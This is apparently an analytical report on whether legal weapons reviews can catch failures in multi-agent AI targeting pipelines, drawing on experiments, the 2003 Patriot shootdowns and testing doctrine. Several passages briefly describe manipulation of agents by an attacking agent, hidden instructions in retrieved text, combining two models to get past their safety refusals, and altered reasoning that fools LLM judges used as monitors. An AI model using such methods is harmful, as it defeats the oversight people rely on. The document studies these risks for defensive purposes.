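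The chain as a whole fits best under "methods of warfare", since the air force now has a new, regular way of deciding where and when to use its bombs. Yet states seem to review methods less often than equipment. US policy does not specifically require reviews of methods, and the Dutch commission had done only one by 2017. Even if connecting the programs creates something new in law, somebody still has to notice that and ask for a review. Otherwise the air force's files will contain two approvals and two decisions that no review was necessary, but nothing about what happens when the scheduling program moves a strike from morning to evening.

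## How can a pipeline fail when every part has passed its tests?

A pipeline can fail even when every part has passed its tests, because testing the parts separately doesn't show how they work together. Two programs may make the same mistakes, or give correct answers that rest on different assumptions. Later stages may treat an early guess as a fact, and the officer at the end of the pipeline may stop checking its output closely. Several such weaknesses occurred together in 2003, when American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. Experiments with groups of AI agents have since produced related failures, mostly on office and coding tasks.

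### When stages share their mistakes

A second check adds protection only if it catches what the first one missed. The depot pipeline example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how much this matters.

Suppose the drones photograph 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. Detection forwards the objects that look military, identification labels them, and the officer approves or rejects each nomination. In separate tests, detection and identification each forward 95 per cent of the military objects and 5 per cent of the civilian ones. The officer approves every military object nominated and rejects 90 per cent of the civilian ones.

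If the errors are independent, a mistake at one stage does not make a mistake at the next more likely, so the error rates can be multiplied. Detection wrongly forwards 495 of the 9,900 civilian objects. Identification lets through 5 per cent of those, about 25, and the officer fails to catch a tenth of them.

Now suppose the errors overlap. For example, detection mistakes a lorry carrying long pipes for a rocket launcher. Identification uses the same image and makes the same mistake, and the officer sees that image too. In such cases identification rejects only 60 per cent of detection's mistakes, and the officer rejects only half of the rest.

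| | Military objects left | Civilian objects left, independent errors | Civilian objects left, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| After detection | 95 | 495 | 495 |
| After identification | about 90 | about 25 | 198 |
| After the officer's check | about 90 | about 2.5 | 99 |
| Wrong share of approved targets | | 2.7% | 52% |

The overlap produces 40 times as many wrong targets without changing any stage's separate score. If engineers test identification on all 9,900 civilian objects, it still wrongly passes 495 of them, or 5 per cent. Detection also got 198 of these wrong, but in the pipeline it would have removed the other 297 before they reached identification. The separate test counts all 495 errors equally, although only the 198 can cause harm.

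The officer's score can hide the same problem. An officer who rejects half of those 198 difficult objects and about 91 per cent of the other 9,702 still rejects 90 per cent overall.

Some overlap is likely in practice. A blurred image is hard for every program that uses it, and programs trained on the same data tend to fail on the same inputs. Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on one or two foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses, can fail together for the same reason. An air force that buys its programs from different companies may therefore get less protection than it expects if those companies started from the same model. Correlated errors can also make a test result look more certain than it is, even when the average is about right.

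### Correct outputs that contradict each other

Attacks on the 90 correct targets in the example can still be unlawful if the scheduler uses a morning estimate of civilian harm for an evening strike, as in the depot case.

Suppose the apartment block beside the depot has 5 people at home in mid-morning and 55 in the evening, and a strike would kill one in five of those present. The program correctly estimates one death for the morning, but the evening strike would kill 11. If the air force requires a general's approval only when it expects more than five deaths, the evening strike goes ahead without that approval. If ten of the 90 targets have the same mismatch, the proposals understate the expected deaths by 100 in total. More accurate detection or identification would not prevent these deaths, because all ten targets were correctly identified as military.

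Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem in a planning system that assigns supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each agent produces a workable plan, but the plans may assume different force positions or timetables. The contradiction appears only when another program combines them. Human staff used to notice such contradictions while coordinating their plans, and that check disappears when software does the coordinating. An officer who had estimated the casualties personally would probably have asked when the aircraft were due.

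This problem is older than modern AI. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which examines where autonomous systems need human judgement, cites earlier research on accidents caused by interactions among controllers, even though every component worked as designed.

### How a guess becomes a fact

An error can also seem more credible as it moves through a pipeline. Suppose the identification component labels a building "military" with 62 per cent confidence. The harm estimator uses only the label, not the percentage. The scheduler then receives a list of targets, and the officer sees the words "military target" with no sign of the original uncertainty, even though nobody has found any new evidence.

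In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system maintains a picture of the battlefield while officers change shifts. The system passes on its observations and inferences without marking which is which. An officer who takes over at midnight may see an enemy unit on the screen without being able to tell whether a sensor detected it or the software inferred it.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case from a forecasting experiment in which agents worked in sequence, and the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Adding a critic to a pipeline may therefore not help if the critic tends to side with the majority. These are single cases,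 so they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

Language models may make this harder to notice because they can pass on assumptions as ordinary sentences. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that combines battlefield data and sends other components a message saying it is now tracking trucks in a remote area. Given that message, a component might attribute a radar reading of 45 miles per hour and a camera reading of 38 to the same vehicle. If the second vehicle were actually an ambulance driving behind the truck, it would disappear from the data before any later stage could process it.

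Mistakes can also return to the start of the pipeline. If staff add every approved target to the data that programs use to recognise new ones, one wrongly approved warehouse makes similar warehouses look more suspicious. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that such failures often take time to emerge and grow, so tests of single questions and answers generally miss them.

An error does not always grow, since a later stage may correct it or not use the faulty data. Richard and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that the outcome depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

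### The same parts, connected differently

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves mathematically that models that testers judge safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Experiments have also measured how much the same model's performance changes with the software around it.

*MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested three mid-priced language models in three frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools and to other agents. It used three sets of tasks, for 27 combinations, and kept the agents' roles and tools the same. Within the same framework, the best and worst models differed by 14.2 percentage points on average. With the same model, the best and worst frameworks differed by 12.4 points, so the choice of framework mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Both figures probably include some chance variation, because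 even identical systems would not score the same every time.

In one of their tests, which resembles a security problem that a military system might face, an attacking agent tried to manipulate another agent that was planning a trip. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash resisted 60 per cent of the attacks in the LangGraph framework and 94 per cent in LlamaIndex. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did best in LangGraph out of the three frameworks, resisting 96 per cent. A tester who knew only Haiku's results would have recommended LangGraph, the framework in which Gemini was easiest to manipulate.

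Emde and colleagues also traced one composition failure in detail. The framework smolagents requires a model to use a tool at every step, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini responded by repeatedly asking the simulated user for clarification. When it reached the limit of five questions, it misunderstood the error message and tried to ask again up to 23 times. It often finished the task, but processed at least ten times as much text as the other models. Neither the other models in smolagents nor GPT-5-mini in the other frameworks did this. On an office task this wastes money, but in a targeting pipeline the delay could leave an estimate of civilian harm out of date.

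In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) changed which agents could message each other while keeping the model and the task the same. In large groups, coordination success fell from above 90 per cent with a suitable arrangement to below 30 per cent with an unsuitable one. When up to 100 agents had to agree on a single answer, they succeeded consistently only if each could contact all the others. Sparser connections worked well when agents needed information only from their neighbours.

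The depot pipeline has only five stages, so these percentages do not apply to it, but the reason for the failures does. The scheduler could not allow for the time of day the harm estimate was based on, because the third program never sent it that information.

Better models remove some of these problems. In another experiment, Orogat and colleagues required models to write a plan in a fixed format before solving a problem. The small model Qwen-7B broke the format on 85 per cent of a set of school mathematics questions, and its accuracy fell from 13 to 3 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never broke the format and lost little or no accuracy. But the older GPT-4.1 fell from 86 to 60 per cent on harder mathematics questions without making any formatting errors, so formatting does not explain every loss.

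These results count against the strongest claim in the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), that larger models amplify problems with the arrangement of agents. They are compatible with the paper's narrower finding that changing only the order in which agents respond can greatly change the result. A more capable scheduler might check when the harm estimate was made, but only if the pipeline gives it a way to do so.

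### Why the human check gets weaker

The officer at the end of the depot pipeline scored 90 per cent in a test, but knew that the test contained mistakes to find. On duty, the officer may approve hundreds of sound proposals before a bad one arrives.

Richard and colleagues summarise decades of research on people who supervise automated systems. As automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves and the workload often falls, but the people in charge understand the situation less well and cope worse when the automation fails. Those who only monitor a system notice failures later and need time to work out what is happening before they can step in. In studies of people who supervise ships or vehicles remotely, the time available is one of the best predictors of whether they take over successfully, and often matters more than their experience.

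Overlapping errors would also reduce the time the officer has for each nomination. In the invented example, about 115 nominations reach the officer if errors are independent, leaving about four minutes for each in an eight-hour shift. If errors overlap, 288 reach the officer, leaving 100 seconds for each. The officer would have to judge more of the difficult cases in less time.

Commanders may not notice that the check has weakened. According to Richard and colleagues, approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving its proposals becomes routine. An officer who approves 98 per cent of the time may have excellent software or may have stopped reading the proposals. Records of which proposals officers reject, and why, would help show which is happening.

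On-screen explanations can help people decide better when to rely on a system, but they can also increase over-reliance if they are tiring to read or make the output sound more plausible. In the depot case, a clearer display of the morning estimate would only have reassured the officer.

Most of this research concerns other kinds of automation, such as ships and vehicles, and Richard and colleagues did not assess how well officers can supervise AI agents in military command. The research gives good reason to doubt that the officer would still catch 90 per cent of the errors after six months, but it can't be used to estimate what the new percentage would be.

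### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of its board of inquiry's findings, published in May 2004, lists several faults, none of which explains the accident on its own.

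The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the aircraft's descent towards the base matched them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Military aircraft carry equipment called IFF (identification friend or foe), which transmits a reply to a coded radio signal. The Tornado's IFF did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed, and the crew probably did not know. The Patriot battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its soldiers could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about other aircraft in the area.

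The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat and given little attention to false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have classified it differently.

The missing IFF reply weakened two checks at once. The computer used the lack of a reply as one sign that an object was hostile, and the soldiers also got no reply when they queried the aircraft. Both results came from the same fault, so the second only appeared to confirm the first, as with the overlapping errors in the depot example.

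On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. An investigation by US Central Command found that the aircraft had been mistaken for an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the system was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. When a missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system fired automatically, although nobody had given an order to shoot. Automatic mode was safe while the launchers were on standby, and making them ready was a sensible precaution, but the combination launched the missiles.

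In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had done its main job well. It had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed hits and one probable hit. The panel traced the attacks on friendly aircraft to unreliable friend-or-foe identification, poor links between air-defence units, and largely automatic operation, in which soldiers learned to trust the software. Operating that way suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

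The panel also pointed out that there were many chances for something to go wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were about 60 Patriot units, so units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very unlikely combination of faults could be expected to happen occasionally.

Defects in individual parts, as well as their composition, contributed to the shootdowns. Engineers could have found the overly broad criteria by examining the classification software alone, and training exercises had already revealed the problems with IFF. But no single defect made the Tornado's loss inevitable. A working IFF, a better view of air traffic or a longer wait might each have saved the aircraft.

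### How often do groups of agents fail?

The best-known attempt to classify such failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied seven frameworks in which several language-model agents work together on tasks such as writing software or solving mathematics problems. Six expert annotators helped them analyse records of what the agents wrote and did. The systems failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of tasks, depending on the framework.

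The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. In the 2025 analysis, about 42 per cent of failures came from how people had specified the task or designed the system, 37 per cent from poor coordination between agents, and 21 per cent from inadequate checking of the result. The most common kind, at 17 per cent, was repeating a completed step.

The depot failure most resembles two of the rarer kinds in the taxonomy: missing, incomplete or incorrect checks, which made up about 13 per cent of the failures, and agents withholding relevant information from each other, which made up less than 2 per cent. Most of the failures in these systems were more obvious.

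The version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference covers more than 1,600 records. The researchers developed the categories from 150 of them. Their human annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled a larger set of records. These automatic labels need some caution, because *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that language models judging the same outputs may disagree about why a system failed. It also found that faulty runs often finish without an error message.

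The failure rates in MAST are a poor guide to current systems, because the agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are far weaker than those available in late 2026. The study also did not first check that each agent could do its own part correctly, so some of the failures may be a weak model's mistakes, which a test of that model alone would have caught.

### When an effect is smaller than chance variation

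Measuring the whole system does not automatically solve this problem, because the system's results vary from run to run. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 100 customer-service tasks under two set-ups, one that let agents share warnings about earlier failures and one that did not. On the first attempt there were no earlier failures to warn about, so the two set-ups should have done equally well.

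They still differed by 10 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, the difference was zero. Across both runs, the difference averaged 5 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to +12. In the first run, another comparison showed a gap of 18 points, which looked statistically significant, but in the second run the gap was 3 points in the opposite direction.

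Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then looked at ten published improvements attributed to better coordination between agents. Seven were smaller than 12 points. Richard and colleagues cite this as a sign that the effects testers look for can be smaller than a system's own variation. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy are more cautious. They call the comparison illustrative, because the ten results came from different models, tasks and measures, and any of them may be real. The variation also depends on the task, and in a smaller test with airline bookings it was close to zero.

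The sample-size calculations are more useful for a targeting pipeline. For customer service, a reliable test would need about 250 tasks to detect a 10-point change and about 1,000 to detect a 5-point change, even if both set-ups attempted the same tasks. In the invented example, the jump in the share of wrong targets from 2.7 to 52 per cent would be obvious after a few dozen cases. A rise from 2.7 to 5 per cent would nearly double that share, but could easily go unnoticed in a trial of 100 cases.

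### Do findings from office tasks apply to targeting?

These findings may not all apply to other kinds of software. Most of the experiments used language models that send each other written messages. A pipeline like the one in the depot example could instead combine an image classifier, a statistical estimate and a scheduling program. These would not misread an error message or ask a user the same question 23 times, but they could still make the same mistakes as each other or rely on conflicting assumptions, since neither problem requires language.

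The findings apply more directly to new systems such as the Pentagon's Agent Network. Davidovic expects armed forces to use language-model agents more and more to combine data and manage battles, because these agents can interpret free-form reports and follow goals that a commander states in plain words. It is unclear how far this has gone in practice.

Targeting also gives less feedback than office work. A coding agent can run its program and see at once whether it works, while an air force may need weeks to learn that a building it destroyed was a school, if it learns at all. Overlapping errors could therefore persist longer than they did in the experiments. But an armed force may have trained analysts, legal advisers and several levels of approval, which a customer-service experiment lacks. They would catch some of the errors, provided they do not all rely on the same summary.

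Richard and colleagues acknowledge that no operational tests have demonstrated the problems they describe in military systems, and that they inferred these problems from the properties of AI agents and from descriptions of test methods. The Patriot cases come from real combat, but they involved much older software. None of this supports a numerical estimate of how often a modern targeting pipeline would fail.

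The experiments also mostly did not include an adversary. Customers and people working on software projects do not usually try to deceive the agents that serve them, but an opposing army would look for inputs that make several stages fail together.

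## Can a legal review catch failures that arise only from the combination?

A legal review can catch some failures that arise from combining programs before a pipeline enters service, especially contradictions between two programs' specifications and mistakes that the programs share. It is much less likely to catch failures that develop during use, such as when an officer gradually stops checking proposals. Engineers' testing methods have a similar weakness, because most rely on a system continuing to behave as it did in the test. Some states are adapting their reviews to AI, but lawyers disagree about when a changed system needs a new review.

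### The depot pipeline under review

Suppose the air force in the depot example belongs to a party to the Protocol, and its lawyers have agreed to review the whole pipeline. Their procedure combines common features of the national systems described earlier. The pipeline has four weaknesses, each of which can be detected only with a particular kind of evidence.

| Weakness | Evidence that would reveal it |
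|---|---|
| The two image programs make the same mistakes | Both programs' results for the same objects |
| The scheduler uses a morning estimate of civilian harm for an evening strike | The two programs' specifications side by side, or a trial with a long delay |
| The officer stops checking proposals closely | Records of rejections over months of real use |
| A program's behaviour changes although nobody has declared an update | Repeated measurements after entry into service |

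The review begins when the project team notifies the lawyers. If the notice lists four products, the lawyers will probably ask for a separate file on each. Including a diagram of what each program sends to the next would let them see from the start that the scheduler receives the harm estimate without the hour it applies to.

Reviewers could find this contradiction most easily by reading the documents. The third program's specification might define its output as the casualties expected when the images were taken, while the scheduler's specification treats the figure as a fixed property of the target. Anyone who read both definitions would notice the mismatch before any testing. But each manufacturer describes only its own product, and if the lawyers divide the files among several experts, perhaps nobody will read both. Reviewers could also learn from the documents that programs might share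 mistakes, for instance if two manufacturers trained their image programs on the same archive. The manufacturers may not want to disclose that. Goussac and Liivoja report in their 2025 article for the Lieber Institute that contractual and proprietary issues can stop companies and governments from sharing such information.

Whether the tests reveal the shared mistakes depends on how engineers run them. Separate reports would show an unremarkable error rate for each program. If engineers gave both programs the same images and compared the mistakes, they would see the overlap without a field trial. A trial of the whole pipeline would also expose it, because about half of the approved targets would be wrong. But that trial could easily miss the outdated estimate. The officer taking part knows it is a test, and if aircraft stand ready throughout, each strike follows its estimate within minutes,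 before the estimate can go out of date.

The lawyers then apply the law to whatever evidence they have. If tests showed that half of the approved targets were wrong, the lawyers would have good reason to doubt that forces could use the pipeline lawfully, but two separate reports that each showed a 5 per cent error rate would not give them that reason, since the law sets no maximum error rate. Reviewers traditionally leave proportionality and precautions to the commander, but Buchan argues that they must still consider whether a new system makes those rules harder to obey. An estimate that omits the hour clearly makes them harder to obey, so a lawyer who considered this could find the problem even if the tests had missed it.

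Good test results may also be misleading. Buchan writes that if developers cannot explain why a program distinguishes soldiers from civilians so well, its success may be "more luck than judgement". An adversary could also alter a school bus's appearance so that software mistakes it for a military vehicle. In a pipeline, one such disguise might lead both image programs and the officer to make the same mistake, one that never occurred in the trial.

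If the technical experts cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, Buchan suggests strict conditions, such as purely defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control at all times. The depot pipeline already meets the last condition on paper, because an officer approves every strike, so imposing it would not make that officer look more carefully.

The wording of a condition can determine whether it works. For Where's Daddy?, the Israeli program that tracks people to their homes, Buchan thinks a review must require a careful assessment of civilian harm before each attack and remind commanders to consider waiting until fewer civilians are at risk. If the air force's lawyers required an estimate of civilian harm before every strike, the morning estimate would satisfy the rule. If they required an estimate for the planned time of the strike, someone would have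 to make a new one for the evening.

The conditions on a program's approval can also get lost when its output passes to another program. Buchan imagines an armed driverless vehicle that tells soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer can give the commander a checklist of these conditions, and the commander can look at the weather. But if the reviewer approved the depot pipeline's identification program only for clear images, a label based on a foggy image would look the same to the officer as any other.

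When the pipeline enters service, officers use the finished screen with every connection running, perhaps for the first time, so this would be a good moment for a thorough review. But Buchan notes that a review at this stage may be more streamlined if the system passed an earlier one. That makes sense for a missile that has not changed since its trials, but less sense for a pipeline whose parts have only just started working together.

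The last two weaknesses develop after the lawyers have finished. Over six months the officer rejects fewer and fewer proposals, and one program's behavior changes because it has learned from the targets that staff approved. Under the British rule, any change in a system's use or capability requires a further review, but nobody has noticed that the program changed. A log of rejected proposals would give some warning about the officer, but it would probably stay at headquarters unless the lawyers had made regular reports a condition of approval.

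### What 240 testing practices assume

Lawyers depend on engineers for most of this evidence, so their review depends on what the engineers' methods can show. Richard and colleagues examined this question for AI agents in military command and control. They screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. The practices covered eight subjects, including performance, security and teamwork between people and machines, and ranged from tests of single components to monitoring after deployment. The researchers also interviewed a dozen experts in July and August 2026.

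The analysis covers what each method assumes about the system under test. It includes an assumption only if the method's description states or directly implies it. Eight assumptions met this standard, and AI agents weaken all of them.

| What testers assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Agents put together new sequences of actions while running |
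| They know what inputs the system will receive | Agents choose their own sources, and a retrieved text may contain hidden instructions |
| The connected tools and systems are fixed before deployment | Agents can gain tools, data sources and further agents later |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, so an early difference can change the whole result |
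| Results remain valid until somebody declares a change | An agent's memory can change its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents break goals into smaller ones and reorder their priorities |
| Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | One agent's input is whatever another agent has just written |
| A person can supervise the system effectively | The system is hard to understand, changes over time and leaves little time to step in |

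The first assumption fails in a scenario where an agent proposes troop reallocations. It proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and reassigning the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both in the same class and might examine only the harmless one. The category "reassign a unit" leaves out the military situation, which is where the two proposals differ.

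The assumption of a fixed objective is difficult to test for another reason. An agent may reorder a commander's priorities because new intelligence has arrived, as the army intended, or because it has misunderstood the commander. Both can produce the same list of priorities, so a tester who sees only the list cannot tell which happened.

Richard and colleagues use the idea of an assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, evidence for them and an argument that connects the two. They think agents damage the argument, but they do not conclude that the test results are false. Suppose an identification agent labelled 95 per cent of objects correctly in May. That result remains true in October, but it no longer shows how accurate the agent is, because five months of stored experience may have changed its behaviour. A file could therefore contain every test that the rules require and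 still not justify using the system.

The study concludes that the documented practices cannot support broad claims about a whole system, such as "this planning system is safe for use in command and control". Narrower claims, such as that the system works in a specific role under stated conditions, are possible if the methods behind them mature. Makers of automated vehicles already define the roads, speeds and weather each vehicle is designed for, then test within those limits. Armies could copy this approach, although an enemy will try to create conditions that nobody listed.

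A narrow claim can also concern the path to a result. Testers would check which tools an agent used and in what order, because an agent can reach an acceptable final answer through an unsafe step. Since people cannot read every record, some developers have language models judge them. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. They therefore consider such judges better suited to finding cases for closer study than to certifying a system.

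Engineers can also enforce a few critical rules while the system runs. For example, a separate program could block any proposal whose harm estimate is more than an hour old. This seems the most useful of the narrow claims for a legal review, because it turns a condition of use into something engineers can test. It works only for precise rules like this time limit, not for rules like "the expected harm must not be excessive."

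The fourth kind of claim concerns how much results vary between runs. Testers repeat a task many times with the same model, settings and starting memory. They can then say that the variation stays within a certain range and look for behaviour outside it after deployment.

### Testing the combination itself

For systems of several agents, Richard and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system as well as its parts. They cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker combined two AI models. Each model alone complied with fewer than 3 per cent of the harmful requests, but the attacker succeeded 43 per cent of the time by using both. The experiment shows that models with good individual safety scores can still produce a poor result together. Because the attacker chose the combination deliberately, the 43 per cent figure does not predict how often a military pipeline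 would fail.

Testing every combination is difficult because there are so many. Suppose testers vary five features of the depot pipeline: the hour of the estimate, the hour of the strike, the weather, the type of target and the officer's workload. With three options for each, there are 243 combinations, but a well-chosen set of 11 trials can include every pair of options. The depot failure needs only one pair, a morning estimate and an evening strike, so at least one of the 11 trials would include it.

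This shortcut depends on most failures coming from interactions between a few features, which researchers have not confirmed for systems of agents. It also helps only if testers think to include both hours as separate features. A lawyer who understands the rule on precautions could suggest that without knowing anything about test design.

Some evidence can come only from actual use. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and periodically running a sample of real inputs through it, to see how far the version in service has drifted. Test results could also expire on a set date, with a named official responsible for what remains uncertain. The decision to use the system would then be revisited throughout its service life.

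The study relies on public documents, so classified programmes may have solved problems that appear unsolved. Official texts also leave out much of what experienced testers do informally. The researchers chose their interviewees through personal contacts, and most of the remedies the study discusses have not yet been tried in command and control. The study also excludes rule-based programs and conventional machine learning. If the four programs in the depot example are of these older types, the study applies to them only by analogy.

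Its most important limit for a legal review is that Richard and colleagues did not assess how testers could restore confidence in human supervision, such as the officer's. That would require experiments with people, which were outside the material they reviewed, and a stable measure of the system's own performance against which to judge whether operators trust it too much. They call this the largest gap. Until researchers fill it, a promise of human oversight rests on the presence of an operator, with little evidence of what that operator can catch.

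### How reviewers are adapting

Government lawyers have started to compare how they review AI. Australia's defence department convened a meeting in Sydney in March 2023. Articles of War's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* describes how, before the meeting, researchers identified common themes in what states had told the United Nations about autonomous weapon systems (AWS), including the independence of reviewers and which changes require a new review. The researchers then drew up 18 points for discussion, which the meeting refined into a list of elements of good practice.

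Experts from eight states attended a second Sydney meeting in April 2024. The meeting report by Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja, Jevglevskaja and Goussac, summarised in barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024), lists eight themes, including the security of the systems, the role of industry and whether a review is a process or an outcome. None is specifically about combining systems, but the question of process or outcome is still relevant, because a continuing process could cover connections that staff make later, which a single certificate cannot.

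At a third meeting, held in Geneva in March 2025, officials again presented their national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Goussac, Liivoja and four colleagues have also been preparing *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, which was still forthcoming when Goussac and Liivoja wrote for the Lieber Institute in 2025. In that piece, the two argue that states must fit their reviews into procurement that is faster and more iterative than before. They also warn against an overly legalistic approach, in which lawyers focus on whether software meets the definition of a weapon and neglect what it does.

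These meetings mainly concerned autonomous weapons that a ministry develops or buys. A pipeline that headquarters staff assemble themselves is closer to what lawyers, soldiers and engineers discussed at an exchange the ICRC held in Kyiv on 15 April 2026. HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026) reports that they discussed how to meet the duty to review when many different groups develop and modify weapons, and when forces add AI decision-support tools. Ukraine has more recent experience of this than almost any other country, so its solutions could be useful elsewhere.

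Reviewers have already had to adapt to software in the case of cyber weapons. According to Buchan, states including France, Germany and Japan accept that an operation can count as an attack even if it only deletes data or stops a network from working. On that view, lawyers must review code that never physically injures anyone, so they already have some practice in reviewing programs whose effects depend on the system they enter. The comparison is limited because a cyber weapon acts on the enemy's computers, while a targeting program acts through the other stages of its own side's pipeline.

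Australia has gone furthest towards reviewing systems throughout their lives. Its April 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, provides for reviews of an autonomous weapon from inception through acquisition and "during its in-service use". An Australian lawyer would have a reason to review the weapon again a year after its approval, when users know much more about how it behaves. The provision covers autonomous weapons, however, so the depot pipeline might fall outside it.

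### When does a changed system need a new review?

Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon, means or method of warfare, so the dispute is about when a change makes an existing system new. Buchan would require a review only after a material change and rejects the view that AI systems need continuous review. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* supports a similar standard of "significant changes". According to an officer at the 2016 round table that the ICRC describes, Belgium reviews a weapon again if a modification, such as an added accessory, alters its function. Connecting a scheduler to a harm estimator resembles adding an accessory, since neither program changes but together they do something new.

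By contrast, Buchan cites Australia's guide and an article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders as favouring reviews throughout a system's life. Their case is strongest for systems that learn, because if a program's behaviour can shift without an update, there may be no single event that counts as a material change.

Small updates cause a similar problem. Suppose the identification program wrongly labels 5 per cent of civilian objects as military, and each quarterly update raises that rate by a tenth. The first update takes it to 5.5 per cent, which hardly seems material. Each update in the first two years adds less than one percentage point, but after all eight the rate is 10.7 per cent, more than double what the lawyers approved.

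Good arguments nevertheless support Buchan's position. The word "new" must exclude something, or the treaty would require states to review all their weapons all the time. A threshold also saves lawyers from examining every trivial update and lets commanders rely on an approval until something important happens.

Continuous measurement by engineers and occasional review by lawyers would meet most of the concerns on both sides. Lawyers can keep the standard of material change but compare the current system with the version that reviewers last approved, instead of with last month's version. The eight small updates then add up to one large change. Engineers would still need to measure the system regularly, because the comparison requires data on both versions.

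How large a change must be is still an open question. Richard and colleagues describe the right threshold for revalidating or withdrawing a system as a primary unresolved issue, and the lawyers' terms "material" and "significant" are not numerical. For the depot pipeline, a sensible threshold would be based on the share of approved targets that are wrong, since a change in one program's error rate could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the next stage catches.

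A system can also need a new review without changing. Buchan argues that if a state's legal obligations change, it must check again whether its existing weapons comply. This could become important if states agree on new rules for autonomous weapons.

### Do these failures belong to the commander's lawyers?

One objection to using weapons reviews for this purpose is that the evening strike on the depot is a targeting error, which the people planning the attack are best placed to prevent. The Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. Unlike a ministry lawyer who reviewed the software two years earlier, an adviser at headquarters could ask when the aircraft will arrive and who will be at home then.

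This is right about the individual attack. If an officer sees a warning that an estimate is out of date and ignores it, no review could have prevented that, and the officer and the commander are responsible. Some mismatches will also arise from coincidences that nobody could have foreseen.

But the depot failure would happen again whenever the pipeline schedules a strike for a different time of day. That makes it part of the system's normal use, which a reviewer must judge. The adviser at headquarters would also struggle to discover it, because the adviser sees the same summary as the officer, with the same hour missing, and may have only minutes to read it. Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, conclude that a review of AI used in targeting needs to assess whether the system complies with targeting law, as well as with the rules that reviewers traditionally apply to weapons.

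The review and the later advice also depend on each other. Participants in the 2023 Sydney meeting, whose report Buchan quotes, wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions for which reviewers had approved a system, including the command and control arrangements. With that information, an adviser could tell whether a proposed use needed a further review or only ordinary legal advice. In the depot case, an adviser who knew that reviewers had approved the harm estimator only for immediate strikes would have reason to question an evening attack.

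### Can national reviews replace international rules?

A broader objection is that states should not be the only judges of their own AI systems. According to the introduction to the Lieber Institute's series on legal reviews, many people consider existing law, including reviews, inadequate for autonomous weapons and want new law, while many others would prefer more clarity about existing law. Liu and Harjani (2026), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, identify this question as central to the future of regulation and attribute the divisions between governments mainly to geopolitical tensions and the interests of defence industries.

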